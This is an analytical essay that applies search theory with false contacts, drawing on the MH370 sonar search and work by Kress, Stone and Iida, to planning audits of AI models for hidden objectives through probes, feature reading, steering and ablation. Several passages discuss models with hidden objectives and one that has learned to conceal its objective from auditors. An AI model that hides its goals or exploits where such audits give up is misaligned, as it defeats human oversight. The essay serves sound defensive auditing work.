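The ATSB's 2017 report includes records from Fugro, its main survey contractor, that can be used to estimate how much effort false contacts take up in a real search. Fugro's reviewers on shore picked out 2,626 contacts in the sonar images, and Fugro sent 615 of them to the ATSB in reports that three people had reviewed. Both main reviewers had picked out only 225 of those 615, so a single reviewer would have missed many contacts that seemed worth reporting.

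Fugro's vessels logged 17,115 hours of search operations, not counting the preliminary mapping of the sea floor. Dividing the number of contacts by those hours gives a rough ν. The ATSB's figure of about five hours per inspection by remotely operated vehicle underestimates τ because it leaves out the ship's travel. The search area was five or six days' sailing from port, and the ship carrying the vehicle worked on the inspections between October and December 2016. If the campaign took 60 days (an invented round figure), each of its 39 sites took about 37 ship-hours.

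| Contacts investigated | Number | Total time relative to broad search, τ = 5 | Total time relative to broad search, τ = 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every contact the reviewers picked | 2,626 | 1.77 | 6.7 |
| Every contact forwarded to the ATSB | 615 | 1.18 | 2.3 |
| As many as the searchers inspected | 82 | 1.02 | 1.18 |

These figures are illustrations, and the last row is probably a little high because the 82 inspections cover the whole search, while the hours are Fugro's alone. Inspections appear to have added between 2 and 18 per cent to the time spent on broad search. Inspecting every contact the reviewers picked would have added at least 77 per cent. Turns also delayed the search. The ship *Fugro Equator* was towing kilometres of cable, so it took 10.2 hours on average to turn round at the end of a search line, as long as two inspections.

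The reviewers achieved this saving by raising the threshold after the sonar survey, at the risk that the aircraft was among the contacts nobody inspected. *Ocean Infinity Proposes New Search for MH370*, a post on an independent analyst's blog, considers whether the sonar detected parts of the aircraft that nobody fully investigated because they lay outside a larger debris field. The ATSB studied sonar maps of earlier crashes and concluded that the wreckage of a Boeing 777 would very likely cover more than 200 by 200 metres. If that is right, a strict size threshold would work well, but it could miss an isolated piece every time.

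The search shows that ν can change, though it doesn't test the formulas for detection, since one search that found nothing gives no estimate of λ. By July 2015 the searchers had covered about 57,000 square kilometres, and the ATSB reported more than 420 contacts, or at least one per 135 square kilometres. The remaining 63,000 square kilometres produced at most about 240 more, or one per 260. Marking cannot explain most of this fall, because the ships covered most places only once. The terrain, the sonar equipment and the analysts' standards may all have contributed.

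### What the formulas assume

Several of the assumptions behind the formulas are unlikely to hold exactly, but the direction of the error is usually clear.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Calculated chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| The target is in the area searched | The model has no hidden objective, or the instrument looks in the wrong place | Too high |
| Each look gives a new chance of detection | The instrument misses the target for the same reason every time | Too high |
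| The search path crosses itself at random | The searcher covers the area systematically | Too low |
| False contacts are equally common everywhere | They are concentrated where the target is most likely to be | Too high early on |
| False targets are as easy to detect as the target | They are easier to detect | Too high |
| τ includes all the work | The searcher leaves out preparation, travel or second opinions | Too high |
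| The searcher investigates every contact | The searcher ranks contacts well and skips the least promising | Too low |
| Marks remain valid | The auditor trains a new autoencoder and the marked features have no counterpart | Too high |

McCray gives a reason to expect false contacts near the target. An airliner's flight recorder will be surrounded by other pieces of the aircraft, each of which is a false target for searchers looking for the recorder. An audit could have the same problem if fine-tuning creates many harmless features on related subjects along with the hidden objective. Where clutter varies between regions, the order in which the auditor searches them also affects the result.

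McCray treats all contacts as indistinguishable before investigation and calls this assumption conservative. That is true as long as the auditor's ranking tends to put real contacts ahead of false ones. If a real hidden objective tends to produce faint or oddly labelled features, a ranking by strength would put those features near the bottom of the list, and an auditor who stopped halfway down would do worse than the formula predicts.

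Some of these errors are small. If false targets are much easier to detect than the real one, the searcher may have to investigate all 20 instead of 18 before reaching 90 per cent detection, which adds only eight hours to the 187. Chance affects the total time more when the false contacts are noise. The number that arises during 115 hours of broad search averages 46, with a standard deviation of about seven, so the total time has a standard deviation of about 27 hours, compared with about five hours for marked objects.

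The assumption that the target exists can matter far more than any of these. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the model has a hidden objective, the 299-hour search in the noise example has a 9 per cent chance of finding one, even with perfect verification. More hours could raise that to at most 10 per cent.

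## Where to search first when false alarms cost time

The formulas in the previous section treat false contacts as equally common everywhere, so an auditor can't use them to decide where to search first. In practice, a probe may respond to a lot of harmless text at one layer of a model and very little at another. The auditor then has to weigh the chance of finding the target in each layer against the hours needed to check that layer's false contacts.

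Kress and colleagues solved this problem for a searcher with a fast, unreliable sensor and a slow, reliable verification team. In their example, a hostage is hidden in one of several city blocks. The sensor examines one block at a time, and when it signals a detection, the team goes to the address it indicated. If the hostage is not there, the team searches the rest of the block and either finds the hostage or rules out the block.

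Let π be the current probability that a region holds the target, c the time for one look at it, and C the time needed to clear it after a false alarm. All of these, along with p and q, can differ between regions. Kress and colleagues proved that, to minimise the expected time to find the target, the searcher should look next in the region with the largest

pπ / (c + qC).

The numerator is the probability that the next look detects the target, and the denominator is the average time a look takes when the target is elsewhere. If q is zero everywhere, the score becomes the detection probability per hour of looking, which is the classical rule. The score leaves out the time needed to rescue the hostage because that time depends on where the hostage is, not on the order of the search.

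### Why swapping two looks proves the rule

Suppose a searcher plans to look at region 1 and then immediately at region 2, and considers swapping the two looks. If neither look detects the target, both orders take the same time on average and give the searcher the same information. The order matters only when one look detects the target and makes the other unnecessary.

Looking at region 1 first detects the target with probability p₁π₁. That saves the look at region 2, which would have taken c₂ + q₂C₂ hours on average, since the target is not there. Looking at region 2 first saves c₁ + q₁C₁ hours with probability p₂π₂. Region 1 should therefore come first if

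p₁π₁(c₂ + q₂C₂) > p₂π₂(c₁ + q₁C₁),

and dividing both sides by the two bracketed terms gives the rule.

Kress and colleagues extend this to a whole plan. They take any plan that doesn't start with the highest-scoring region and swap the look at that region with the look before it, repeating until that region comes first. No swap makes the plan slower. A false alarm removes a region and leaves a smaller version of the same problem, so they can prove the theorem by induction on the number of regions.

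The searcher can also work out the order in advance, because a look at one region does not change the other regions' probabilities relative to each other. The searcher only needs to calculate the order assuming that no look produces a contact, follow it, and skip any region that an investigation has cleared.

### A noisy layer and a quiet one

In an invented example, an auditor is choosing which of two layers to search first. Each look runs a probe over a batch of text and takes one hour at either layer (c = 1). Clearing a false alarm takes ten hours (C = 10). Layer A (π = 0.5, p = 0.8, q = 0.6) is more likely than layer B (π = 0.3, p = 0.6, q = 0.05) to hold the hidden objective, but at layer A the probe also fires on a lot of harmless text, such as fiction and quoted speech. The remaining 20 per cent of the probability is spread over other layers.

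If the auditor ignores false alarms, A comes first, with a score of 0.40 against B's 0.18. Counting the time they take reverses the order, because A's score falls to 0.4/7, or 0.057, and B's only to 0.18/1.5, or 0.12. Starting with B saves more time on average, because an 18 per cent chance of avoiding A's seven hours saves 1.26 hours, while a 40 per cent chance of avoiding B's 1.5 hours saves 0.6.

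| Hours to clear a false alarm (C) | Score of A | Score of B | Look first at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.18 | A |
| 2.5 | 0.16 | 0.16 | Either |
| 10 | 0.057 | 0.12 | B |
| 100 | 0.0066 | 0.030 | B |

If the first look at layer B produces no contact, B's probability falls from 30 to 15 per cent and layer A's rises from 50 to 61 per cent. A's score is then 0.069 and B's 0.061, so the auditor searches A next. If neither layer produces a contact, the auditor alternates between them for several more looks.

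A stricter threshold at A could also change the order. If it lowered p to 0.5 and q to 0.1, A's score would rise to 0.25/2, or 0.125, slightly above B's.

The first row of the table also describes a team with enough investigators that the broad search never has to stop. Kress and colleagues show that when every look takes the same time and investigation causes no delay, looking where pπ is largest gives the highest chance of detection for any number of looks. Such a team would therefore start with A if it wanted to finish as early as possible, but would still start with B if it wanted to use the fewest hours of labour.

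Similar rules exist outside military search. *Search and detection of failed components in repairable complex systems* (Kriheli and Levner, 2013) develops one for inspectors who can overlook a broken part or raise a false alarm about a working one. The inspectors search until they reach a chosen level of confidence.

### When the first contact has to be right

If investigation takes far longer than looking, c hardly matters. When C is also the same everywhere, the order depends only on

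pπ / q.

Kress and colleagues prove that this rule maximises the probability that the first contact is the target. That goal makes sense if sending a team is dangerous, or if an auditor has time to investigate only one contact before a model's release. In the example, A scores 0.67 and B scores 3.6. With one look at each layer, starting with B gives a 56 per cent chance that the first contact is the target, and starting with A gives 47 per cent.

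The rule can rank a region first even when contacts in another region are more credible. Suppose one region has π = 0.6, p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, and another has π = 0.3, p = 0.8 and q = 0.2. A contact in the first region has a 71 per cent chance of being the target, against 63 per cent in the second. But the second region scores higher, 1.2 against 0.96, and should come first. The order matters only when both regions would produce a contact, one true and one false. The probability that the second region's contact is true and the first's is false is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12, while the probability of the reverse is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.096.

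Kalbaugh (1993), in *Optimal Search Density for a Stationary Target Among Stationary False Targets*, studied how to spread a fixed amount of search time over an area to maximise the chance of finding a target among randomly scattered false contacts. The searcher must decide at once whether each contact is the target, with no second look, and classifies contacts correctly only with given probabilities. The search ends when the searcher decides that a contact is the target. Kalbaugh derived conditions that any best plan must meet, and wrote an algorithm that finds a plan meeting them when the target's position follows a normal distribution and the false contacts are evenly spread. Other plans may meet the same conditions, so the algorithm's plan may not be the best.

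A formula from Kish and colleagues, whose airborne weapon was in the same position, shows how such a search depends on clutter. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere along the flight, and m is the average number of false targets that the sensor would accept over the whole flight, the chance of attacking the target is

p(1 − e^(−m)) / m.

The factor after p is the chance that the weapon reaches the target before accepting something else. With the paper's best fixed threshold, m is about 0.64 and that chance is 74 per cent. If two areas each have their own π, p and m, the swapping argument gives each the score pπ/m. A searcher who must commit should therefore begin in the area with the most expected detections per expected false acceptance, which is the same principle that gives pπ/q.

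Committing at the first plausible contact may still be a mistake if better evidence is coming. *When Is Information Sufficient for Action?* (Atkinson, Kress and Lange, 2016) considers a searcher who receives unreliable tips about a terrorist's hiding place and can raid only once. Waiting brings more tips but gives the terrorist time to attack. With two possible hiding places, the best policy is to raid as soon as one is probable enough. More reliable tips can raise that threshold, because the next tip is then worth waiting for. With more than two places, a single threshold is generally not enough. An auditor who can report only one finding before a deadline faces much the same choice.

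### Why the likeliest place can be a poor place to look

If p, q, c and C are the same everywhere, all of these rules reduce to looking in the most likely region. Richardson (1973), in *ASW Information Processing and Optimal Surveillance in a False Target Environment*, a report on anti-submarine warfare, tested a search with uneven clutter. A simulated submarine sat in one of three cells. Looking in its cell produced a response with probability 0.8. Looking in an empty cell produced a false response with probability 0.7 if it was the first cell and 0.1 if it was either of the others. After each look, the searcher named the cell most likely to hold the submarine, and Richardson counted how often the answer was right. The searcher did not investigate responses and so never learned for certain whether an answer was correct.

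Richardson ran four policies 400 times each, starting with the three cells about equally likely.

| Policy | Choice of the next cell | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | The cell that gives the best chance of a correct answer after one more look | Good early, slightly behind later |
| Most information | The cell expected to reduce uncertainty most | Success approached certainty |
| Likeliest cell | The cell with the highest current probability | Clearly worse than the others |
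| Rotation | Each cell in turn | Good |

The policy of searching the most likely cell did badly because it didn't account for how little a look at the first cell reveals. A response there multiplies the odds that the submarine is in that cell by only 0.8/0.7, or 1.14, while a response in either of the other cells multiplies the odds for that cell by eight. Richardson measured uncertainty by entropy, −ΣP ln P, which is largest when all cells are equally likely and zero when one is certain. Information can also be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. An initial look at the first cell provides 0.008 bits on average, and an initial look at one of the others provides 0.365, more than 40 times as much.

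The problem was worse when Richardson gave the noisy cell a prior of 75 per cent and the others 15 and 10. The likeliest-cell policy did only slightly better than picking a cell at random, weighted by the prior, and naming it every time. Suppose the submarine is in the second cell. A searcher who looked only in the first would need around 60 looks on average before the first cell's probability fell to the second's. A look in the second cell would produce a response with probability 0.8, and a single response would make that cell the likeliest.

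Another test had nine cells, and searching any of the first eight gave no information. The first cell had the highest prior, 20 per cent, so the likeliest-cell policy searched it forever, and its success rate never rose above 20 per cent. The one-step-ahead policy could also get stuck. Once no single result would change the searcher's answer, the policy scored every cell as equally useless and fell back on the likeliest one. Rotation was slow but kept returning to the ninth cell, the only informative one.

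These results don't carry over directly to a search with investigations. With the 75 per cent prior, the rule of Kress and colleagues puts the noisy cell first unless clearing a false alarm takes more than 20 times as long as a look. A response there is weak evidence, but it leads to an investigation that determines whether it came from the target. Richardson's searcher could only accumulate weak evidence. Earlier authors had found information theory disappointing as a guide to search, and Richardson replied that they had studied how to detect a target, whereas his problem was to know where it is.

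An audit falls somewhere between the two models. It can make sense to start with a noisy but promising layer, despite the time lost to false alarms, if investigations are conclusive. If they often end without an answer, the auditor is closer to Richardson's position, and running a probe where it fires on almost everything is mostly wasted effort. The next section covers how long to spend on each investigation.

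### Explaining one feature does not clear a layer

In the hostage example, the team searches the whole block after a false alarm, but an auditor who traces a contact to a feature about fictional lies has explained only one feature in a layer that may have tens of thousands.

The difference is large in the two-layer example. Suppose layer A produces a contact and the auditor shows that it is false. Under the theorem's assumption, the probability that A holds the objective falls from 50 per cent to zero. But if the investigation ruled out only that feature, and the objective would have produced its own contact with probability 0.8, that probability falls only to 17 per cent. An auditor who crossed A off the list would then miss the objective in one out of six such cases.

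The auditor could instead set C to the time needed to clear the whole layer. If clearing it requires explaining 20 suspicious features at ten hours each, C is 200 hours and A's score drops to 0.0033. The theorem then applies, but few teams could spare the time to follow it once A produced a contact.

Treating each feature as its own region would make regions quick to clear, but one run over the text records every feature in the layer at once, so the looks would no longer be separate. It is probably more practical to keep layers as regions and count a dismissed contact as a look that missed. If false contacts are just as common when the target is present, the formula for the score stays the same, except that C is now the time to investigate one contact. The plan changes because A stays on the list and can produce more false contacts on later looks. A's q may also fall as the auditor marks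 familiar false contacts, so the auditor would have to re-estimate it during the search.

Kress and colleagues also assume that moving between regions takes no time, which they note is untrue of many real searches. When switching takes time, finding the best order becomes much harder, and they cite a proof by Wegener that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. In an audit, the switching time may be mainly preparation. If layer B needed 20 hours of work to train an autoencoder before the first look, its score would fall from 0.12 to 0.18/21.5, or 0.008, well below A's. This score undervalues B because the rule considers only one look at a time, and later looks at B need no preparation.

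Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Open-Vocabulary Memory for Long-Term Object Search*, faced several of these problems with a household robot. They chose each view by its probability of showing the object divided by the effort of reaching it, and proved by the same swapping argument that this is optimal in a simplified setting. They listed four ways their robot's task differs from that setting. One object can count as present in several neighbouring places, the effort of travel depends on where the robot is, one view covers several places at once, and verifying a false alarm takes effort without ending the search. They kept the ratio as a rule of thumb and recalculated it after every look.

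The first of these differences probably applies to models too, since a hidden objective may leave traces in several layers. If the objective were certain to be detectable in both A and B, the auditor should start with B even if false alarms took only an hour to clear, because 0.6/1.05 is larger than 0.8/1.6. Doubt about whether the model has a hidden objective doesn't change the order, because it lowers every π by the same factor, but it affects when to give up.

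### Optimal relative to the prior

Every score above contains π, and an auditor's π for a layer will be largely a matter of judgement. Liang Hong's *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* distinguishes two ways to evaluate a search plan in the classical model without false contacts. The plan's *subjective detection probability* is its chance of success averaged over the prior, and its *true detection probability* is its chance of success given where the target actually is. Hong shows that a *uniformly optimal* plan, which has the highest subjective detection probability at every moment, does not necessarily have the highest true detection probability.

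In one of Hong's examples, the target is in the first of two cells, and the searcher gives that cell a prior probability of two thirds. Effort y spent on the cell that holds the target detects it with probability 1 − exp(−y). A second plan puts more effort into the first cell than the prior justifies. With two units of effort in total, the chances of detection are as follows.

| | Optimal plan for the prior | Second plan |
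|---|---|---|
| Average over the prior | 65 per cent | 63 per cent |
| Target in the first cell (the true case) | 74 per cent | 82 per cent |
| Target in the second cell | 48 per cent | 26 per cent |

A searcher with a prior of 80 per cent would have chosen the second plan. It does better here because that extra confidence happened to be right, and the last row shows how much worse it would have done if the confidence had been wrong. Hong had already shown, in *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023), that under mild conditions some other prior always leads to a plan with a higher true detection probability at every moment. That paper left open how to find the plan that is best in this sense, and the later one points out that such a plan would put all its effort where the target is, which requires already knowing the location. The result is therefore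 a reason to examine the prior, but does not offer a better rule.

Hong shows that when two analysts disagree, averaging their search plans can give a higher true detection probability than the usual approach of averaging their priors and finding the best plan for the result. In one example, an analyst with three quarters of the weight is 99 per cent sure the target is in the first cell, and a colleague gives that cell 17 per cent. Averaging the priors gives 78.5 per cent, which loses much of the first analyst's confidence. Averaging the plans keeps more of it, but this helps only if the first analyst is right. The same condition would apply to two auditors who disagree about which layers matter.

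The robot experiments suggest how much a good prior can help. Wang and colleagues tested the same ratio rule with different priors about where objects usually are. The robot found the object in 59 per cent of trials when its prior was learned from 20 earlier trips through each home, compared with 25 per cent when it treated all places as equally likely. An auditor has no comparable record to learn from unless auditors have already found hidden objectives in similar models.

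Without such a record, the auditor can at least calculate how wrong the prior would have to be to change the decision. In the two-layer example, B comes first unless A is more than 3.5 times as likely as B to hold the objective. The assumed ratio is 1.7, so B would still come first even if the prior were fairly wrong. The choice is about as robust to errors in q, since A would come first only if its false-alarm probability were below 0.23 instead of 0.6. Richardson conjectured that the most-information policy would also be robust to a wrong prior, but did not test it.

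The choice of prior matters less in a long search. Hong proves that under the uniformly optimal plan, the true detection probability approaches one as effort grows, provided that the prior does not exclude the target's location and enough effort there would detect the target. An auditor who gives a layer zero probability will never search it, however many hours are available.

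## How long to investigate a contact

In the models covered so far, such as Dobbie's, every investigation identifies the contact. A searcher who can stop early must also decide how long to investigate. Lawrence Stone, J. A. Stanshine and C. A. Persinger analysed this choice in 1972, in *Optimal Search in the Presence of Poisson-Distributed False Targets*, and McCray restates their results. Under a policy of *immediate and conclusive investigation*, the searcher interrupts broad search at every contact and investigates it until they know what it is. Alternatively, the searcher can set a time limit for each contact, return to broad search when the limit runs out, and perhaps resume the investigation later.

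Whether to investigate a contact until it is identified or to set a time limit depends on how the time already spent without an answer changes the chance that the contact is real. Suppose it takes two hours on average to identify the real target and ten to identify a false one. A contact still unidentified after six hours is probably false, because six hours would usually have been enough to identify the real target. If the times are reversed, each hour without an answer makes the contact more likely to be real and gives the searcher more reason to continue. Conclusive investigation is therefore best when false targets take no longer to identify than the real one, but a time limit can be better when the real target is quicker to identify.

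The exact condition uses two quantities. Let a(w) be the chance that an investigation with a limit of w hours identifies the real target, and let m(w) be the average time that the same limit allows a false target to take up. The ratio m(w)/a(w) is the price of a given chance of success, in hours lost to false targets. If it never rises as w grows, a longer limit is always at least as good a bargain, so the searcher should set no limit at all. Suppose investigation identifies the real target at a constant rate r per hour and a false one at rate b. Then

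m(w)/a(w) = (1 − exp(−bw)) / (b(1 − exp(−rw))),

which starts at 1/r for very short limits and approaches 1/b for very long ones. With r = 0.25 and b = 0.5 it falls from 4 to 2, which favours conclusive investigation. With the two rates exchanged it rises from 2 to 4. McCray's thesis calls the ratio "nondecreasing" when stating the condition for conclusive investigation, but then explains that the time per unit of probability never increases. The calculation supports the explanation.

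McCray also simulated both policies, with a baseline in which the real target took an average of 12 time units to identify and false targets took 16. Conclusive investigation did better when the searcher planned the whole search as a single sortie, even though those times favour a limit. Plans with limits did better when the searcher split the time into several sorties and recalculated the plan after each one. This is probably because limits leave some contacts unidentified, and a searcher with only one sortie cannot use any remaining time to return to them.

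### Comparing the next hour with an hour elsewhere

It is worth investigating a contact as long as the next hour on it is more likely to confirm the target than an hour spent elsewhere is to find it. Time spent elsewhere includes both broad search and investigating any contacts it produces.

In an invented example, a contact has a 5 per cent chance of being real. Investigation confirms a real target at a rate of 0.5 per hour, and nothing ever proves a false contact false. Effort elsewhere finds the target at a constant 0.01 per hour. At the start the investigation earns 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 per hour, two and a half times as much as the alternative. After w hours without confirmation, the odds that the contact is real have fallen to

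(1/19) × exp(−0.5w).

The two uses of time are equally good when the probability that the contact is real falls to 0.01/0.5, or 2 per cent (odds of 1 to 49). Solving for w gives 2 ln(49/19), so the searcher should stop after about 1.9 hours. If the contact is real, the investigation has a 61 per cent chance of confirming it by then.

| Initial chance that the contact is real | Time limit | Chance of confirming it within the limit, if real |
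|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | None spent | 0 |
| 5 per cent | 1.9 hours | 61 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 3.4 hours | 82 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 5.0 hours | 92 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 7.8 hours | 98 per cent |

The time limit depends on the logarithm of the odds, so a rough estimate of the initial probability is often good enough, unless that probability is close to 2 per cent. The speed of investigation can matter more. If investigation confirmed real targets at a rate of only 0.2 per hour, the contact with a 5 per cent chance of being real would yield an expected 0.01 targets per hour at the start. That is no more than effort elsewhere would yield, so the searcher shouldn't investigate it.

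In the same example, the time limit also depends on how quickly investigation exposes false contacts. If it exposes them at 0.25 per hour, the odds that an unresolved contact is real fall half as fast, and the limit doubles to 3.8 hours. If it exposes them at 0.5 per hour, the same rate at which it confirms real ones, the probability that an unresolved contact is real stays at 5 per cent. Because it never drops to 2 per cent, the searcher should continue until the contact is resolved.

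A searcher who stops at the limit can return to the contact later. If the easier places are exhausted and effort elsewhere yields only 0.005 per hour, the limit rises to 3.3 hours, so the contact is worth another 1.4 hours. Failure elsewhere also makes each open contact more likely to be the target, which is another reason to return.

### Noise contacts and a deadline

Assuming a constant return from effort elsewhere is unrealistic near the end of a search, because there is no time to investigate a contact found in the last minute. Researchers in Japan worked on this problem for several decades. Y. Sakurai's 1973 master's thesis dealt with false contacts from real objects. In 1979, T. Kisi studied noise contacts, including a search where the aim was to find as many targets as possible before time ran out.

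Koji Iida then studied the search for a single target among noise contacts. *Optimal Investigating Search Plan for Contacts in Two-Stage Search* (Iida, 1992) calls this a noisy search, and calls its two stages broad search and investigating search. Iida (1989) set no deadline and minimised the expected time to find the target. Under that objective, each hour of investigation adds an hour to the search, and confirming the target saves the time the rest of the search would have taken. The searcher should therefore stop investigating a contact when the chance of confirmation per hour falls to one divided by the expected remaining search time. If the rest of the search would take 100 hours on average, this threshold is 0.01 per hour, as in the worked example.

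Iida, Hohzaki and Kaiho (1997), in *Optimal Investigating Search Maximizing the Detection Probability*, added a deadline to the search. A noise contact has no object behind it, so the searcher never gets proof that it is false and must decide when to give up. In one example, the unit of time is the average time needed to confirm a real target, contacts arrive at 0.2 per unit, and half of them are real. With less than 3.85 units left, the searcher should spend all the remaining time on the current contact. The best limit on time spent on one contact drops abruptly once more time than that remains, and in long searches it settles at about 2.57 units. After 2.57 units without confirmation, the chance that the contact is real has fallen from 50 per cent to 7 per cent.

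The deadline matters even more for weak contacts. In another example, 80 per cent of contacts have a 90 per cent chance of being real, but a tenth have only a 10 per cent chance. With ten units of time left, a searcher who ignores a weak contact has a 71 per cent chance of finding the target, while one who stays with it to the end has a 10 per cent chance. Near the deadline, the searcher does better to spend all the remaining time on the weak contact, because they are unlikely to find and confirm a better one in time.

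These models included either noise or false targets, but not both, and assumed that a completed investigation gives the right answer. *An Optimal Investigation in Two Stage Search with Recognition Errors* (Komiya, Iida and Hohzaki, 2006) includes both and allows wrong answers. The investigator can reach a verdict on the target or on a false target, but never on noise. In the paper's examples, the investigator dismisses the real target 40 per cent of the time and confirms a false target just as often. After a wrong confirmation, the searcher chases the object for 60 time units on average before noticing the mistake, in a search that lasts 160. A wrongly dismissed target stays in the area, and the searcher may come across it again.

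The possibility of a wrong confirmation adds a term to the stopping condition. At the best stopping point, the chance of correctly confirming the target in the next moment, given no verdict yet, equals the rate at which a return to broad search would find the target plus the expected loss from a wrong confirmation. That loss is the chance of a wrong confirmation in the next moment, multiplied by the detection probability that the chase would use up. A less reliable investigator should therefore stop sooner. If the investigator in the worked example recognised only 60 per cent of real targets, the limit would fall from 1.9 hours to about 50 minutes.

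Komiya and colleagues calculated the best time limits for investigating four classes of contact, with a 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent chance of being real. Half the contacts in every class were noise, and reaching a verdict on the rest took 20 time units on average. With plenty of time left, the best plan was to ignore the weakest class and give each of the others a nearly constant limit, which was longer for contacts more likely to be real. Near the deadline, the best plan switched abruptly to spending all the remaining time on any contact, including the weakest. It made almost no difference whether the chase lasted exactly 60 units or varied around that average.

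They then removed one source of false contacts at a time. With false targets but no noise, the investigator usually did best to continue until there was a verdict, at least for the more promising classes. With noise but no false targets, it was better to stop early. This agrees with the 1972 condition, since real and false targets in these examples took equally long to identify, while noise never produced a verdict. In the mixed case, a contact from the best class starts with a 40 per cent chance of being real and a 50 per cent chance of being noise. After 20 units without a verdict, those chances are about 22 and 73 per cent.

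The advice about the deadline is less convincing for audits. In this search model, a wrong confirmation only wastes search time, so the loss shrinks to zero as time runs out. But if an auditor wrongly reports a hidden objective the day before an AI model's release, the company may delay the release or retrain a sound model. An auditor can still use the last hours to investigate a weak contact, but should not accept weaker evidence just because the deadline is close.

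### Investigating a suspicious feature

An auditor's main difficulty is that few tests of a feature are conclusive. Three common tests are reading the passages where the feature is most active, *steering* the model by strengthening the feature and watching the output, and removing the feature and retesting the model.

| Test | Can it confirm a hidden objective? | Can it dismiss the contact? |
|---|---|---|
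| Reading passages | No. It shows what the feature responds to, but not what the model does with it | Sometimes, for example if the activity follows a single word |
| Steering | Not alone. It can produce behaviour that the model never shows on its own | Rarely. The auditor may have strengthened the feature too little, or on the wrong prompts |
| Removing the feature and retesting | Only if the auditor already has a prompt that brings out the behaviour, and removal stops it | Rarely. Another part of the model may do the same work |

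The most convincing confirmation is a prompt on which the unaltered model pursues the objective. Steering can help the auditor find one. If strengthening a feature makes a model flatter a fictional examiner, the auditor can write ordinary prompts about examiners and see whether the flattery appears without steering. Removing the feature then shows whether it contributes to the behaviour. Without such a prompt, steering and removal can change how likely it seems that the contact is real, but they seldom settle the question.

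Reading quickly rules out some false contacts but never confirms a real one, so a contact that survives it is more likely to be real than before. An auditor should therefore usually finish the reading. Experiments on the model need a time limit because they are more likely to confirm a real objective than to prove that a harmless feature is harmless.

The auditor should compare whole blocks of work rather than single hours. Comparing single hours would lead the auditor to skip the reading, because reading cannot confirm anything. Suppose an hour of reading dismisses 70 per cent of false contacts and, by mistake, 5 per cent of real ones. If a contact starts with a 5 per cent chance of being real and the reading does not dismiss it, that chance rises to 14 per cent. With the other numbers from the worked example, the auditor should then experiment for up to 4.2 hours.

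| Plan for each contact | Average time | Chance of confirming a hidden objective |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments only, up to 1.9 hours | 1.9 hours | 3.1 per cent |
| One hour of reading, then up to 4.2 hours of experiments on survivors | 2.3 hours | 4.2 per cent |

The plan that starts with reading takes about 0.4 hours longer. Under the first plan, spending that time elsewhere would add only about 0.4 percentage points, so reading first is better. The same comparison applies to a steering experiment that takes three hours to set up, which an auditor would never start if they judged it by its first hour.

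### Objectives that are hard to confirm

One objection to time limits is that they let well-hidden targets through. In the worked example, the searcher abandons 39 per cent of the real targets investigated. If some targets are harder to confirm than others, the searcher will abandon the hard ones more often, and an objective that a model has learned to conceal is likely to be hard to confirm.

Allowing for hard targets can even shorten the limit. Suppose half the real targets in the example take ten times as long to confirm, at a rate of 0.05 per hour, and effort elsewhere still yields 0.01. Investigating the contact now yields less at the start, so the best limit drops from 1.9 hours to about 0.7. The investigation then confirms 30 per cent of the easy targets but fewer than 4 per cent of the hard ones. This limit maximises the overall chance of finding a target, but it may be a poor choice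 if the hard targets are the most dangerous.

Conclusive investigation does not help when a false contact can never be identified as false, because the searcher would spend the rest of the search on the first one. Raising the time limit from 1.9 to 6 hours increases the chance of confirming a real target from 61 to 95 per cent. But there are 19 false contacts for every real one, and the higher limit would add about 78 hours of investigating them. Searching elsewhere for those 78 hours, at a detection rate of 0.01 per hour, would have a 54 per cent chance of finding the target.

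That reply depends on the target being easier to find elsewhere. A concealed objective may be just as hard to confirm through any other contact, so effort elsewhere would yield less too. If both rates fall to a tenth, to 0.05 and 0.001 per hour, the best limit for a contact with a 5 per cent chance is 19 hours. If effort elsewhere still yields 0.002 per hour, the limit is 4.7 hours. An auditor mainly concerned with concealed objectives should therefore estimate both rates for objectives of that type. If the return elsewhere has also fallen, using the confirmation rate for easy objectives would set the limit far too low.

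Repeating a short investigation is also less useful in an audit than in the Japanese models. Iida and colleagues treat each new investigation of an abandoned target as a fresh chance to confirm it, but an auditor who repeats the same steering test on the same prompts will probably get the same result. When the time limit is reached, the auditor should record the tests tried and leave the contact open instead of marking it as false. When the auditor returns to it, they should use a different test or new kinds of prompt.

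## Revising the plan as false contacts accumulate

An auditor who has dismissed a dozen contacts has learned about the probe and the model as well as those contacts. But under the rules so far, the auditor updates the probability that each place holds the target while mostly keeping the false-alarm rates and the expected number of false targets at their starting values.

Lawrence Stone sorted search plans by how much they use such information, and McCray gives the definitions. With a *non-adaptive* plan, the searcher divides the time in advance and keeps to that division until the target turns up or time runs out. With a *semi-adaptive* plan, the searcher follows a fixed plan for a while, then uses everything found so far to make a new fixed plan for the remaining time. With an *adaptive* plan, the searcher responds to each result as it arrives, and the plan allows in advance for possible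 later results.

If μₐ, μₛ and μₙ are the mean times to find the target with the best adaptive, semi-adaptive and non-adaptive plans, Stone showed that

μₐ ≤ μₛ ≤ μₙ.

A searcher who may revise a plan can also keep it unchanged, so being able to revise cannot make the best plan slower on average. But that average is taken over the searcher's prior, so a plan revised from a bad prior may still do worse for the target's actual location, much like the uniformly optimal plans in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*.

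### Two boxes and one false target

An invented example shows why a discovery can change the plan. The target is in box 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise in box 2. The one false target is in box 1 with probability 0.8. Searching a box detects each object in it at a rate of 0.1 per hour, and investigating the false target takes 20 hours.

The searcher can compare detections per hour, counting time lost to the false target, as in the ordering rule from the section on where to search first. Box 1 scores 0.06/(1 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 20), or 0.023, and box 2 scores 0.04/1.4, or 0.029, so the searcher starts with box 2. If the searcher soon finds the false target there, no false targets remain to interrupt the search, and the scores become roughly 0.06 and 0.04. The searcher should then switch to box 1, which a non-adaptive plan doesn't allow.

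Finding the best adaptive plan is harder than applying this score again after each discovery. Once the searcher has marked the false target, the remaining search is a classical one, but its best plan depends on how many hours the searcher has already spent on each box. The planner has to solve that problem for every moment the false target might turn up, in either box, and then work backwards to decide how to divide the hours before the discovery.

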